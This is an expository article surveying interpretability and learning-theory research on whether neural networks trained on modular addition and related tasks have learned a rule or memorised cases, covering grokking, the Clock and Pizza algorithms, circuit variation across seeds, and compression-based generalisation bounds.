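# Four kinds of evidence that a neural network has learned a relation

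## What it means for a network to have learned a relation

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights. A training procedure changes the weights in small steps until the network's outputs match a set of examples. Engineers choose this procedure, but they do not choose what the network learns from it, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks. Two networks can therefore give the same correct answers for different reasons. One may have stored the individual cases, while the other calculates the answers. To tell which a network is doing, researchers use four kinds of evidence: accuracy on unseen cases, the simplicity of the network's internals, experiments that alter its internal states, and the history of its training.

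### The addition table modulo 97

Addition modulo 97 works like addition on a clock with 97 hours. 0 comes after 96, so 50 + 60 gives 13. The table of sums has 97 rows and 97 columns, or 9,409 entries. In a common experiment, researchers train a network on a random 30% of the entries, about 2,823, and test it on the other 6,586.

A relation is a set of tuples, such as all triples (a, b, c) with a + b = c modulo 97. The network's task is to complete a tuple from some of its parts. In this example, it receives a and b and has to supply c. Each of the 97 numbers is presented as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input marks 4 as the successor of 3. The network has to learn anything it represents about order or size from the triples it is trained on.

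A network can fit its training cases by storing them as a table, with one internal unit for each training pair (a, b). Each unit adds 1 if the first symbol is a, adds 1 if the second is b, subtracts 1, and outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. The unit is therefore active only for its own pair, and a single weight connects it to the right answer. With 2,823 such units, the network gets every training case right but can only guess on other pairs, where a guess is right one time in 97. Fitting the training cases in a way that does not extend to unseen ones is called memorisation. The alternative is to learn a rule, a procedure that produces the tuples of the relation without listing them.

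A network can get every training case right without having learned the relation, because it has ample room to memorize the answers. In *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, Mehendale and Chopra (2026) trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on this task. Judging by its dimensions, it has roughly 220,000 weights, while the 2,823 training answers amount to about 19,000 bits. Those answers also don't determine the rest of the table, since the addition table is only one of an astronomical number of tables that agree with them.

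A network that has only memorised its training pairs can still answer some pairs it was not trained on. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that such a network also answered (b, a) correctly for every training pair (a, b), because it adds the representations of the two inputs before doing anything else, so their order cannot affect the answer.

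### Grokking

Held-out accuracy is the share of correct answers on cases kept out of training. In most training runs, it rises along with accuracy on the training cases. Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) reported an exception in *Grokking*, a study of small transformers trained on operation tables. In their best-known example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 answered nearly all its training cases correctly within 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy barely improved until step 100,000 and approached 100% only near step 1,000,000. They used the term grokking for a sharp rise in held-out accuracy long after a network has fitted its training cases.

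The thousandfold delay is partly due to the choice of settings. To show how late generalisation can begin, the researchers trained for ten times longer than usual and switched off weight decay, which shrinks every weight towards zero at each step. On another task, weight decay more than halved the data a network needed, compared with most other changes to the training procedure. With larger training sets, the training and validation curves rose nearly together. For one operation, x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, networks did not generalise within the training budget with any amount of data up to 95% of the table.

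Mehendale and Chopra's runs show the delay on the addition table itself. Of 30 transformers with different random starting weights, 29 generalised within 25,000 steps. All 29 had fitted their training cases by step 250, but their generalisation onset, the first step at which held-out accuracy reaches 95%, ranged from step 6,500 to step 21,000.

The gap makes grokking useful as a research tool. When training and test accuracy rise together, a change inside the network could be related to either. In a grokking run, researchers can compare two checkpoints, saved copies of the network at particular training steps, that both answer every training case correctly and differ only in how they do on the other cases. An internal change between these checkpoints therefore doesn't correspond to a change in training accuracy. However, weight decay also changes the network throughout training. In Mehendale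 and Chopra's transformers, it multiplies the weights by 0.999 at every step, which leaves about 2% of the starting values by step 4,000. That alone makes one of the weight matrices look simpler, even in networks that never generalise. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) adds that acquiring a useful feature is a separate event from both fitting the training data and reaching high test accuracy, and that similar curves can have different causes.

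The delay by itself is poor evidence for a rule. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that predicts from a new case's similarity to the training cases. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) induced it on images, language and molecules and removed it from algorithmic tasks, which suggests that it depends on the conditions of training as much as on the task. Weight decay is not part of the definition either. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, the modular-addition transformers of Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did not grok without weight decay or some other regularisation, but Power and colleagues' division network and a simpler network of Mehendale and Chopra's did. Generalisation also need not last. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse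 in Grokking* (2026) describes networks that lost it after about ten million steps without weight decay.

Small tables let researchers run the network on every possible input at every checkpoint, so held-out accuracy is an exact count rather than an estimate from a sample. Ootani (2026), an independent researcher, makes this case in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, but also warns that changing only the floating-point environment (how the computer rounds its arithmetic) changed whether the network grokked for 16–19% of starting seeds. The overall rate of grokking stayed the same, but because individual outcomes changed so often, a claim based on one run deserves little weight.

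### The trigonometric algorithm

Nanda and colleagues worked out what a one-layer transformer computes once it has generalised from 30% of the addition table modulo 113. They found that it treats addition as rotation. Here p is the modulus and k, the frequency, is a whole number.

1. The first layer places a at the angle 2πka/p on a circle and b at the angle 2πkb/p, and represents each angle by its cosine and sine. This is still a lookup table, but it has one row for each of the p numbers where the memorised table has one entry for each pair.

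2. The middle layers add the angles. With w = 2πk/p, they use the identities cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb). The two results depend on a and b only through their sum. A full turn of the circle changes nothing, so the reduction modulo p comes free.

3. The final linear layer, or readout, gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a+b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a+b))sin(wc), which equals cos(2πk(a+b−c)/p). The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

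4. The readout adds up these scores over several frequencies, and the highest total wins.

The second step is the hard one for a network because it needs products, and a linear layer only forms weighted sums. Nonlinear units can supply the products. For instance, a unit that squares its input turns x + y into an expression containing 2xy. In the transformer, the attention mechanism and the nonlinear units after it compute these products.

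For p = 7, a = 3, b = 5 and k = 1, the angles are 3/7 and 5/7 of a turn. Their sum is 8/7, which is the same position as 1/7. The score for answer c is cos(2π(8−c)/7), which peaks at c = 1, the correct value of 3 + 5 modulo 7. The rows below give the scores for this frequency and for the sums over more frequencies.

| Frequencies | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 | c = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
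| k = 1 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |
| k = 1 and 2 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | −1.12 |
| k = 1, 2 and 3 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

A single frequency is enough to pick the right answer, but its margin over the wrong answers shrinks as the prime p grows. Whichever frequency the network uses, some wrong answer lies only 1/p of a turn from the correct one and scores cos(2π/p). That score is 0.62 for p = 7 but 0.998 for p = 97, so close to the maximum that the network would need enormous weights to separate the two answers confidently. Adding frequencies helps because the closest wrong answers differ from one frequency to another. In Nanda and colleagues' network, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14 but −0.990 at frequency 35, so the sum rules it out. An answer off by 16 scores well at both, so a third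 frequency is needed to lower its total.

He and colleagues' analysis gives another reason why a network needs more than one frequency. When the units square their input, the signal for the correct answer to a pair (a, b) at frequency k is multiplied by cos²(πk(a−b)/p). At any one frequency, this factor is nearly zero for some pairs, so the network needs other frequencies to answer them. Individual units also produce unwanted terms. In a network of 512 units trained on the whole table modulo 23, He and colleagues found that each unit used a single frequency, that all 11 possible frequencies were present, and that the units' phases (the offsets of their waves) were spread evenly, which makes most of the unwanted terms cancel. Even in the idealised case, false peaks about half as high as the true one remain at 2a and 2b.

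The evidence that trained networks follow this scheme is unusually good. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, a sum of cosines at five frequencies accounted for 95% of the variance in the output scores. Four more networks, trained from other random starting weights, each used three or four frequencies, which differed between networks. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026) varied the method that assigns and applies weight updates, and found the same periodic computation under every method that led to grokking. The finding is still limited to particular designs and settings, since networks can reach the same accuracy by other mechanisms.

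### Four questions

Sager and colleagues distinguish the algorithm a network computes from its circuit, the set of components that carry out the computation. With this distinction, "has the network learned addition?" becomes four questions.

1. Does the network answer unseen cases?
2. Is its solution simpler than the table?
3. Does an internal variable play the role that the rule assigns to it? In the trigonometric algorithm, that variable is the angle of a + b, and it has to determine the answer.
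4. When did this arise in training, and by what route?

These questions are logically independent, so a yes to one does not imply a yes to the others. A memorising network with 2,823 separate units fails the first three together, and a tidy trigonometric network passes them together, but a variant of the table network from earlier shows that the answers can differ. Suppose it has 9,409 units instead of 2,823, one for each pair, and an engineer fills in all the answers by hand. It is then 100% accurate on any held-out set, but its solution is exactly as complicated as the table, and nothing inside it represents a + b.

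Mehendale and Chopra found the same mismatch in a trained network, so it is not limited to networks that have no training set and therefore no unseen cases. Their result relies on a count of how much of a network is in use. The weights of a layer form a matrix, which can be split into a sum of simple parts. Each part measures how far the input points along one direction, multiplies that by a number (the singular value) and passes the result on along an output direction. These are the matrix's singular directions. The output direction count is the smallest number of parts, taking those with the largest singular values first, that keeps the network's outputs within 10% of the original. Representational compression is a fall in this count, or in a similar measure of the weights or the activations (the values that the units take for a given input).

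The network has one layer of 128 squaring units. It was trained on 35% of the addition table modulo 97, with an error measure that penalises any deviation from an output of 1 for the right answer and 0 for all others, and it reached 100% held-out accuracy. Its output direction count was 122 of 128 shortly before the generalisation onset, 122 again at step 20,000 and 127 at the end of training. The count for an untrained network of the same design is 116. It is 123 for the negative control, a network of the same design that is known not to have learned the relation because it was trained on randomly shuffled answers. By this measure, the network that generalises perfectly is no simpler than the one that memorised shuffled answers.

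The network has still found the rule, though. Mehendale and Chopra trace the high count to the error measure, which forces the network to reproduce every frequency in the target. Leaving out even one would change the outputs by about 14%. The computation is regular and easy to describe, yet it uses nearly all the available directions. Sager and colleagues similarly found that networks could be accurate on addition modulo 31 while using much of a layer. Depending on how they balanced the updates across units, the same algorithm occupied the equivalent of about 154 or about 254 of the layer's 256 units, with held-out accuracies of 99.8% and 97.6% respectively.

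A network can also be simple, or compute the sum internally, and still give wrong answers. A network that always answers 0 is as simple as a network can be, but it is right in only one of 97 cases. If the readout of a network that runs the trigonometric algorithm is shifted by one place, the network answers a + b + 1. Its accuracy drops to zero, although it still represents the angle of a + b and that angle still determines the output.

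The fourth question is about how the network was trained, but a network can compute a relation without any training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that a two-layer network whose weights are set by a cosine formula with random phases gives the correct sum modulo a prime with probability approaching 1 as the number of units grows. Trained networks can also learn the relation in different ways. Nanda and colleagues found that with enough data, the training and test losses fall together, with no delay between them.

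## What accuracy on unseen cases shows

A high score on unseen cases rules out some explanations of a network's success but not others. Which ones it rules out depends on how the researcher chose the cases.

### Four ways to hold cases out

The usual method removes entries of a table at random, so every symbol still appears in training. When 30% of the addition table modulo 97 is used for training, each number appears about 29 times as the first input and 29 times as the second. A network with one unit per training pair gets only 1 in 97 of the missing entries right, so high accuracy rules that network out. Middling scores are harder to interpret. The memorising network of He, Wang and colleagues, which also answered (b, a) correctly after training on (a, b), would score roughly 30% on such a split, because about 30% of the missing entries are reversed versions of trained pairs. Putting both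 orders of a pair in the training set or both in the test set removes this advantage.

A random split leaves trained entries all around each missing one. Researchers can instead withhold a whole class of combinations while still including every item in training. In a task called transitive inference, the learner trains on neighbours in a ranking (A > B, B > C), then has to order items further apart, such as A and C. Cheng and Lippl (2026), in *A mathematical theory of balancing relational generalization and memorization*, derived what a simple learner does on a version of this task in which one trained pair may break the ranking. Their learner is kernel ridge regression, which behaves like a very wide network that trains only its last layer. For an untrained pair of items j and k, its output is r_j − r_k, the difference between the ranks it has given them. For a trained pair, the output is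 m·y + (1 − m)(r_j − r_k), where y is the taught answer (+1 or −1) and m lies between 0 and 1. The term m·y is a lookup table, and it grows when the learner's features respond to the pair as a whole rather than to each item separately. Success on distant pairs rules out a pure lookup table, since the table contributes nothing there, but it doesn't show that the learner answers the trained pairs by rank too.

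Unseen items never appear in training. Testing a network on them is unreasonable when the items are arbitrary symbols. The first layer of the trigonometric algorithm holds one row of values per symbol, and training doesn't fit the row for a symbol that never appears. A network could run the algorithm perfectly on 96 numbers and still fail on the 97th, and that failure would not be evidence that it hadn't learned the rule. The test is reasonable when the input itself contains information about the new item, as a picture of a new shape does. Success then rules out any solution that depends on recognising particular items.

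The last option is to test values outside the training range. Suppose a network that writes its answers in digits trains only on pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 96 whose sum is below 97. Ordinary addition and addition modulo 97 agree on all 4,753 such pairs, so a random split of them cannot distinguish the two rules. Pairs with larger sums can, since 50 + 60 gives 110 under ordinary addition and 13 under addition modulo 97. Success outside the range rules out procedures that match the rule only inside it. Failure can result from the network's architecture. Rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, give a standard feed-forward network a function made of finitely many linear pieces. Far enough out, such a network follows a straight line, so it cannot continue a parabola however well it fits one between 0 and 10.

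### How much a perfect score is worth

If a network gets a fraction p of cases wrong, the chance that it makes no errors on 1,000 random cases is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% at about p = 0.3%. So if a network makes no errors on 1,000 random cases, we can say with 95% confidence that its error rate is at most about 0.3%. For n cases without an error, the limit is about 3/n. An error rate of 0.3% would still mean about 20 wrong answers over the 6,586 held-out entries of the addition table.

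The bound applies only to the population from which the researcher drew the cases. A thousand random sums of three-digit numbers leave four-digit numbers untested. They can also miss rare failures among three-digit numbers. A network that failed whenever the two numbers were equal would err on 1 pair in 900, and would still get all 1,000 sums right about a third of the time. The bound is also invalid if the researcher used the same 1,000 cases to pick the best of several networks, because the chosen network may have scored well partly by luck. Finally, the bound covers only one trained network. For the training procedure, the sample consists of training runs, and 30 successes in 30 runs only bound the share of runs that fail at about 9.5%.

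### Why the answers do not reveal the mechanism

Testing every case removes the sampling error but doesn't show how the network computes its answers. The hand-filled table of 9,409 units and a perfect trigonometric network give the same answer to every pair, so no list of questions and answers can distinguish them. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem about experiments in general.

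In their framework, an experimenter has a set of permitted actions, each of which consists of putting the network in some state, letting it run and recording some of its variables. Each possible mechanism assigns a probability distribution to the outcomes. The experimenter wants a procedure that wrongly asserts a claim about the mechanism with probability at most α, whatever the true mechanism is. Suppose the claim is true, but a rival mechanism for which it is false gives the same distribution for every permitted action. The procedure is then equally likely to assert the claim under both mechanisms. Asserting it under the rival would be an error, so this probability is at most α. With α = 5%, the experimenter therefore has at most a 5% chance of establishing the true claim, however many trials they run.

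If no rival comes arbitrarily close to matching the true mechanism on every action, evidence does accumulate. Its rate is

D* = max over w of the infimum over θ′ of Σ w_a · KL(P_a(θ) ‖ P_a(θ′)),

where θ is the true mechanism, θ′ ranges over the mechanisms that falsify the claim, w_a is the share of trials spent on action a, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how well the outcomes separate two distributions. A procedure that is sure to assert the claim eventually needs at least log(1/α)/D* trials on average. To establish that a success rate is above 90% when it is really 94% takes at least 293 trials at α = 5%. If the true rate is 92%, it takes about 1,260, since halving the gap roughly quadruples the cost.

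What an experimenter can learn about a system depends heavily on which actions are permitted. The same paper describes a recurrent network (one with feedback loops) of four noisy units and a chain without loops. In both systems, the output two steps after the input matches it with probability 0.578 from every starting state, so an experimenter who reads the output only at that step can't tell them apart, however many trials they run. They could do so by reading the output after one step or three, or by recording a single interior unit, which gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

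### Equally accurate networks with different circuits

The theorem allows for rivals but doesn't show whether training produces them. To find out, He, Wu and colleagues trained 30 recurrent networks with six hidden units each. The networks read six-bit sequences and reported after every bit whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. The researchers then replaced the values of some hidden units with those units' values on a different sequence, and counted how often the output followed the other sequence. For it to do so more than 90% of the time, they had to replace at least two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

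They also examined six language models with the GPT-2 small architecture, which has 144 attention heads (components that move information between words). OpenAI trained one, and the other five differ from one another only in their random seed. Each prompt named two people, repeated one of the names and stopped where the other name belonged. For example, if Mary and John are out shopping and John hands someone a drink, the model should answer "Mary", the name that occurs only once. In the table below, the middle columns give the best success rate of sets drawn from each model's 14 most influential heads, and the last two give the number of heads needed to pass a threshold.

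| Model | Task accuracy | One head | Two heads | Three heads | Needed for 90% | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 small | 99.6% | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 99.2% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 98.9% | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 99.7% | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 99.5% | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
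| Seed 777 | 99.8% | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

The pattern extends to larger models. Three Qwen2.5 models each recalled the capitals of countries with at least 99.9% accuracy, but the model with 1.5 billion parameters needed exactly two attention heads, while the models with 0.5 billion and 3 billion needed exactly three.

Circuits that differ in these ways can still run the same algorithm. For example, a network tracking parity has to carry forward a single bit, which it can spread over two units or four. The counts also depend on the threshold. At 90%, the five models that differ in seed all need two heads. At 95%, some need two and others three, although the success rates of their best pairs are within seven percentage points of each other. Four of those five pairs combine a head from layer 8 with one from layer 10, which looks more like variations on one design than five designs.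 OpenAI's model is a clearer exception, since none of its pairs in the table's pool succeeds even half the time.

Sampling error is another problem with such counts. He, Wu and colleagues tested the common practice of scoring every candidate set on a batch of prompts and accepting the claim if any set clears the threshold. When a claim was false by half a percentage point, this practice accepted it 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% of the time with 2,000.

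### The Clock and the Pizza

A difference in algorithm would be stronger evidence than a difference in circuit size, and modular addition may provide an example. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained one-layer transformers on addition modulo 59. Clock is their name for the algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found, which adds two angles by multiplying their cosines and sines. In transformers whose attention they had fixed to a constant, they found what they took to be a different algorithm, which they called the Pizza.

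1. The Pizza also places a and b on a circle, at the angles wa and wb, with w = 2πk/p.

2. It then averages the two points. The midpoint lies inside the circle, at cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)). All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, though they can fall on either side of it.

3. To get from half the angle to the full angle, it uses absolute values, which ReLUs compute easily. The approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t doubles the angle and removes the ambiguity about the side.

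4. The score for a candidate answer c is |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)), where the Clock's is only cos(w(a+b−c)).

The Pizza's weakness is that the extra factor nearly vanishes for pairs almost opposite each other on the circle, whose midpoint is close to the centre. The factor in He, Wang and colleagues' analysis is the square of this one, so it nearly vanishes for the same pairs. For p = 59 and k = 1, a difference of 29 shrinks the score to 0.027 of its full size. When Zhong and colleagues left the constant-attention network only one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%. With three circles, it was 91.4%, while the standard transformer, which they classed as a Clock, kept 100%.

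Both networks answer every pair correctly, so we have to compare their scores to tell them apart. In the single-circle version of the constant-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula about 75%. The researchers also measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation in the correct answer's score is unrelated to a − b. The result was 0.17 for this network and 0.85 for the standard one. When they gradually increased attention across many training runs, networks switched rather abruptly from Pizza to Clock. Many networks used neither. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in clean circles, and others used lines or more complicated curves.

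Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this contrast in *On the geometry and topology of representations*. They downloaded Zhong and colleagues' two networks, grouped the units that share a frequency, and analysed the inputs each group receives after the attention step. In both networks, two directions accounted for more than 99% of the variation, and the points filled a disc, as midpoints do, so the supposed Clock looked like a Pizza. The paper supports this with a proof that if each unit receives a wave in a plus a wave in b, the inputs must form a disc when the two waves have equal phases, and a torus, the surface of a ring, when the phases are independent. Neither case produces the Clock's circle, and the researchers conclude that the Clock does not arise naturally in practice. They did find the torus in a network that receives its two inputs side by side instead of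 added together.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also treats the two as one algorithm, at a more abstract level. A group of units with frequency 15 repeats about every 3.9 numbers (59/15), so it narrows the answer down to numbers roughly four apart. Other frequencies leave other sets of candidates, and only the correct answer is in all of them. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, in which a number's remainders under several divisors identify it. At a more detailed level, *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that Zhong and colleagues checked the angle-doubling step only by listing its outputs for all inputs. This does not show how the units carry out the step.

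Zhong and colleagues based their contrast on output scores and on how those scores respond to small changes in the inputs, while the disc appears earlier, where the units receive their input. Both findings can be correct if the later stages compensate for the disc's weak spots to different degrees. In that case, the Clock is a poor description of how the standard transformer adds, but the two networks still differ measurably. Whether they use two different algorithms depends on how finely one describes an algorithm. Accuracy doesn't help to decide this, since it is 100% throughout.

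### Rules with exceptions

So far, each network has had one relation to learn. English verbs mostly form the past tense with "-ed", but a speaker also has to memorize exceptions such as "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this situation. Each input is a random vector labeled +1 or −1. For most inputs, the label depends on which side of a hidden plane the input is on (the rule). For a fraction ε, a coin toss decides the label (the facts). The learner doesn't know which labels follow the rule.

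For the learner, this training set is equivalent to one labelled by the rule with a share ε/2 of the labels wrong, but Farné and colleagues score the learner differently. They measure one error on new inputs, judged by the rule, and another on the stored facts, judged by the labels the learner saw. With ε = 10%, they found that a linear learner could not get both errors reasonably low at any strength of regularisation (the penalty on large weights). A linear learner that found the hidden plane exactly would get half the facts wrong. A kernel learner with ReLU features could fit nearly all the facts and still follow the rule well on new inputs. Its features have a part linear in the input, which can represent the rule, and a nonlinear remainder, which can store individual cases.

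A single accuracy figure is misleading here. If 10% of the held-out cases are also labelled by coin toss, a learner that has the rule exactly right will score 95%, because it gets half of those cases wrong. The amount of data also limits accuracy. With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, no method can get its error on the rule below 20.1%, so an accuracy of about 80% is close to the best possible, even if it looks like partial failure. The ReLU learner came within half a percentage point of that limit when tuned for the rule.

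Stored exceptions can also cause wrong answers about unrelated pairs. Cheng and Lippl ranked nine items and added one trained pair that put item 6 above item 4, which creates a loop (4 > 5 > 6 > 4). Their learner could store the loop and still order the other items correctly, but only for some combinations of features and regularisation. In other settings, the exception distorted the ranks. They rose across the loop instead of falling, so an item after the loop, such as item 7, could end up above an item before it, such as item 3. When Cheng and Lippl fine-tuned pretrained language models on ordered relations, the models made the same kind of systematic mistake. A wrong answer on an unseen pair therefore doesn't always mean that the learner lacks a ranking.

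### Laws that training has not reached

Low accuracy may also mean that the training data don't determine the answer, or that the network hasn't learned it yet, and these two explanations call for opposite responses. Rydel (2026) separates them for a simple class of networks in *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning*. Each entity has a position in space and each relation is a displacement, so "a stands in relation x to b" means that position a plus displacement x equals position b. The law to discover is that one z-step equals an x-step followed by a y-step, or x + y − z = 0.

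Three facts are enough to determine this law: a + x − b = 0, b + y − c = 0 and a + z − c = 0. Adding the first two and subtracting the third cancels a, b and c and leaves x + y − z = 0. In general, the data determine the law if and only if some weighted sum of the training constraints gives it. If the z-facts share no entities with the x- and y-paths, no such sum exists, and a network can fit every fact perfectly while violating the law.

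A network can take a long time to learn a law even when the training data determine it. In the simplest networks, the error on such a law is a sum of terms that each shrink exponentially, at a rate set by how strongly the data constrain the corresponding part of the solution. Rydel trained networks on 16 determined laws at once, in 200 random worlds. The median time to reliable answers ranged from 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data) for the fastest law to 21,438 for the slowest. Someone testing at epoch 10,000 would have seen the networks succeed on some laws and fail on others, even though the data determined all 16.

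More training does not help when the training facts leave the law undetermined. In a second experiment, networks that kept training on the same facts stayed between 2.6% and 10.9% accuracy on withheld cases, depending on their depth. After Rydel added one fact that settled the law, otherwise identical networks reached 77.4% to 100% within 2,000 epochs. Researchers can apply the criterion before training starts, so if a network fails, they can tell which kind of failure it is.

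The theory covers only linear networks and laws that work by addition. Whether an unseen case counts as "determined" depends on what the network can represent, and in the theory each relation has to be the same displacement for every entity. The addition table modulo 97 has no such restriction, so a network that fills in its missing entries correctly does so partly because of its design and training procedure.

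### Whether behaviour is enough

One could object that this standard is too strict. A network that completes every tuple of a relation has captured everything the relation contains. People credit a child with knowing how to add based on the child's answers, without looking inside the child's head. On this view, learning a relation should mean behaving correctly over a wide enough range of cases, and the mechanism is a separate subject.

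When a relation is a finite table, there are good reasons to judge whether a network has learned it by its answers rather than its method. The Clock and Pizza algorithms both add, and it would be odd to deny that a network tracks parity just because it uses four units where another uses two. Testing a network on all 9,409 entries shows whether it completes the relation.

Ordinary addition has infinitely many cases, and a finite set of test cases can't distinguish it from addition modulo a number larger than every sum in the set. A test with no errors bounds the network's error rate within the population the test sampled, but not outside it. Expecting the network to add correctly beyond that population requires an assumption about how it computes.

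Even on a finite table, two networks with identical answers can respond differently to new training or to the loss of a unit. Suppose a researcher introduces a new symbol for the number 7 and teaches each network one sum with it, 7 + 5 = 12. In a trigonometric network, this sum can fix the new symbol's place on the circle, and the other sums follow. The hand-filled table needs a new unit for every pair that contains the symbol. Deleting a unit from the table removes exactly one answer, while deleting one from a trigonometric network with hundreds of units would hardly change the network. A defender of the behavioural definition can save it by counting these responses as behaviour, but the definition then includes experiments that alter the network. Measuring accuracy on unseen cases involves no such experiments.

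## What compression shows, and how the choice of measure changes the answer

One line of code computes a + b modulo 97, while the table of the same relation has 9,409 entries. If a network has a much shorter description than the table, it can't be storing the table and has probably found a rule. This argument depends on a theorem about description length, but most published measures of compression in networks count something else, and they can give different results for the same network.

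### Why a short description supports generalisation

A hypothesis here is any complete set of answers to the 9,409 questions. Before seeing any data, a researcher fixes a code that gives each hypothesis its own string of bits and in which no string is the beginning of another. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls such a code a description language. If a hypothesis has a string of L bits, a fraction 2^−L of all longer strings begin with it. No longer string can begin with two of the code's strings, so these fractions add up to at most 1. This is Kraft's inequality, and it means only a few hypotheses can have short strings.

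1. Take a hypothesis that is wrong on more than a fraction ε of cases. The chance that it gets n independent examples right is below (1 − ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn).

2. Allow this hypothesis a chance of δ · 2^−L of fitting by luck, where L is its length in bits. Setting e^(−εn) equal to that allowance gives ε = (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n.

3. By Kraft's inequality, the allowances of all hypotheses add up to at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every hypothesis that fits all n examples has an error of at most (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/n, with its own L.

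*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) applies the same division of the error budget, a weighted union bound, to language models.

For the addition table, n is 2,823. With δ = 0.05, a rule of 500 bits that fits every training case has an error of at most about 0.12. Five hundred bits hold about 62 characters of text, enough for the line of code. Storing the training labels takes about 18,600 bits and gives a bound of 4.6, which is useless because no error rate exceeds 1. For this n, the bound drops below 1 only for descriptions shorter than about 4,070 bits. More data wouldn't help the stored labels, because each new label adds 6.6 bits to the description.

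The bound covers the whole table, including the training pairs, which the hypothesis is assumed to predict correctly. An error of 0.12 over 9,409 entries is about 1,165 wrong answers. All of them would be among the 6,586 held-out entries, so the held-out error could be about 18%.

A researcher has to fix the code in advance. Otherwise they could train a network, assign it the string "0", and claim a description of one bit. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) expresses the same condition in terms of probability. If the researcher gives a hypothesis prior probability P, the best code for that prior describes it in log₂(1/P) bits, so a hypothesis has a short description only if the researcher treated it as plausible before seeing the data.

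Even then, a short description can express the wrong rule. "Add modulo 97, except that 40 + 40 gives 5" takes only about 20 bits more to describe than addition modulo 97, and a random 30% training set leaves out the exception 70% of the time. The bound also doesn't cover cases outside the population that supplied the examples, such as larger sums, where ordinary addition and addition modulo 97 give different answers.

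### Effective rank

Researchers often measure compression by looking at the singular values of a weight matrix. Divide each singular value by their sum to get proportions p₁, p₂ and so on. The effective rank is

exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ),

the exponential of the entropy of these proportions. Four equal singular values give an effective rank of 4. If the proportions are 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, the effective rank is about 1.18, although the ordinary rank is still 4.

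A low-rank matrix can still take many bits to describe. A matrix of rank k with m rows and n columns takes k(m + n) numbers to write down. For a 128 × 512 matrix of rank 1, that is 640 numbers, or 20,480 bits at the usual 32 bits each. Rank 1 is the lowest rank a nonzero matrix can have, so even the simplest nonzero matrix of this size takes more bits than the training labels, unless its numbers can also be encoded in fewer bits.

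Conversely, a short code can produce a matrix of full rank. The constant 1 and the cosines and sines at all 48 frequencies modulo 97, suitably scaled, form a 97 × 97 matrix with 97 equal singular values. Its effective rank is the highest possible, but a one-line formula generates it. The squaring network described earlier is a trained example, since it finds the rule while using nearly all its directions.

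### Description length of the weights

DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues (2024), in *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking*, measured length more directly. They trained small transformers on arithmetic modulo 113 and compressed each checkpoint into a file. They kept only the strongest singular directions of each weight matrix, wherever that left fewer numbers to store, then rounded the remaining numbers to a grid and compressed the result with bzip2, an ordinary file compressor. They searched over the cut-off and the grid size for the smallest file whose network had a loss (the error that training reduces) within a set tolerance of the original's.

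The lossy steps are necessary because much of what the weights contain is noise left over from their random starting values, and noise doesn't compress. When DeMoss and colleagues applied bzip2 to the raw weights, the compressed file size hardly changed during training. The full method showed complexity rising as networks memorised and falling as they generalised. Rounding without the cut in rank produced files about twice as long as the full method did, and it didn't show this rise and fall in the addition and subtraction networks trained with weight decay alone.

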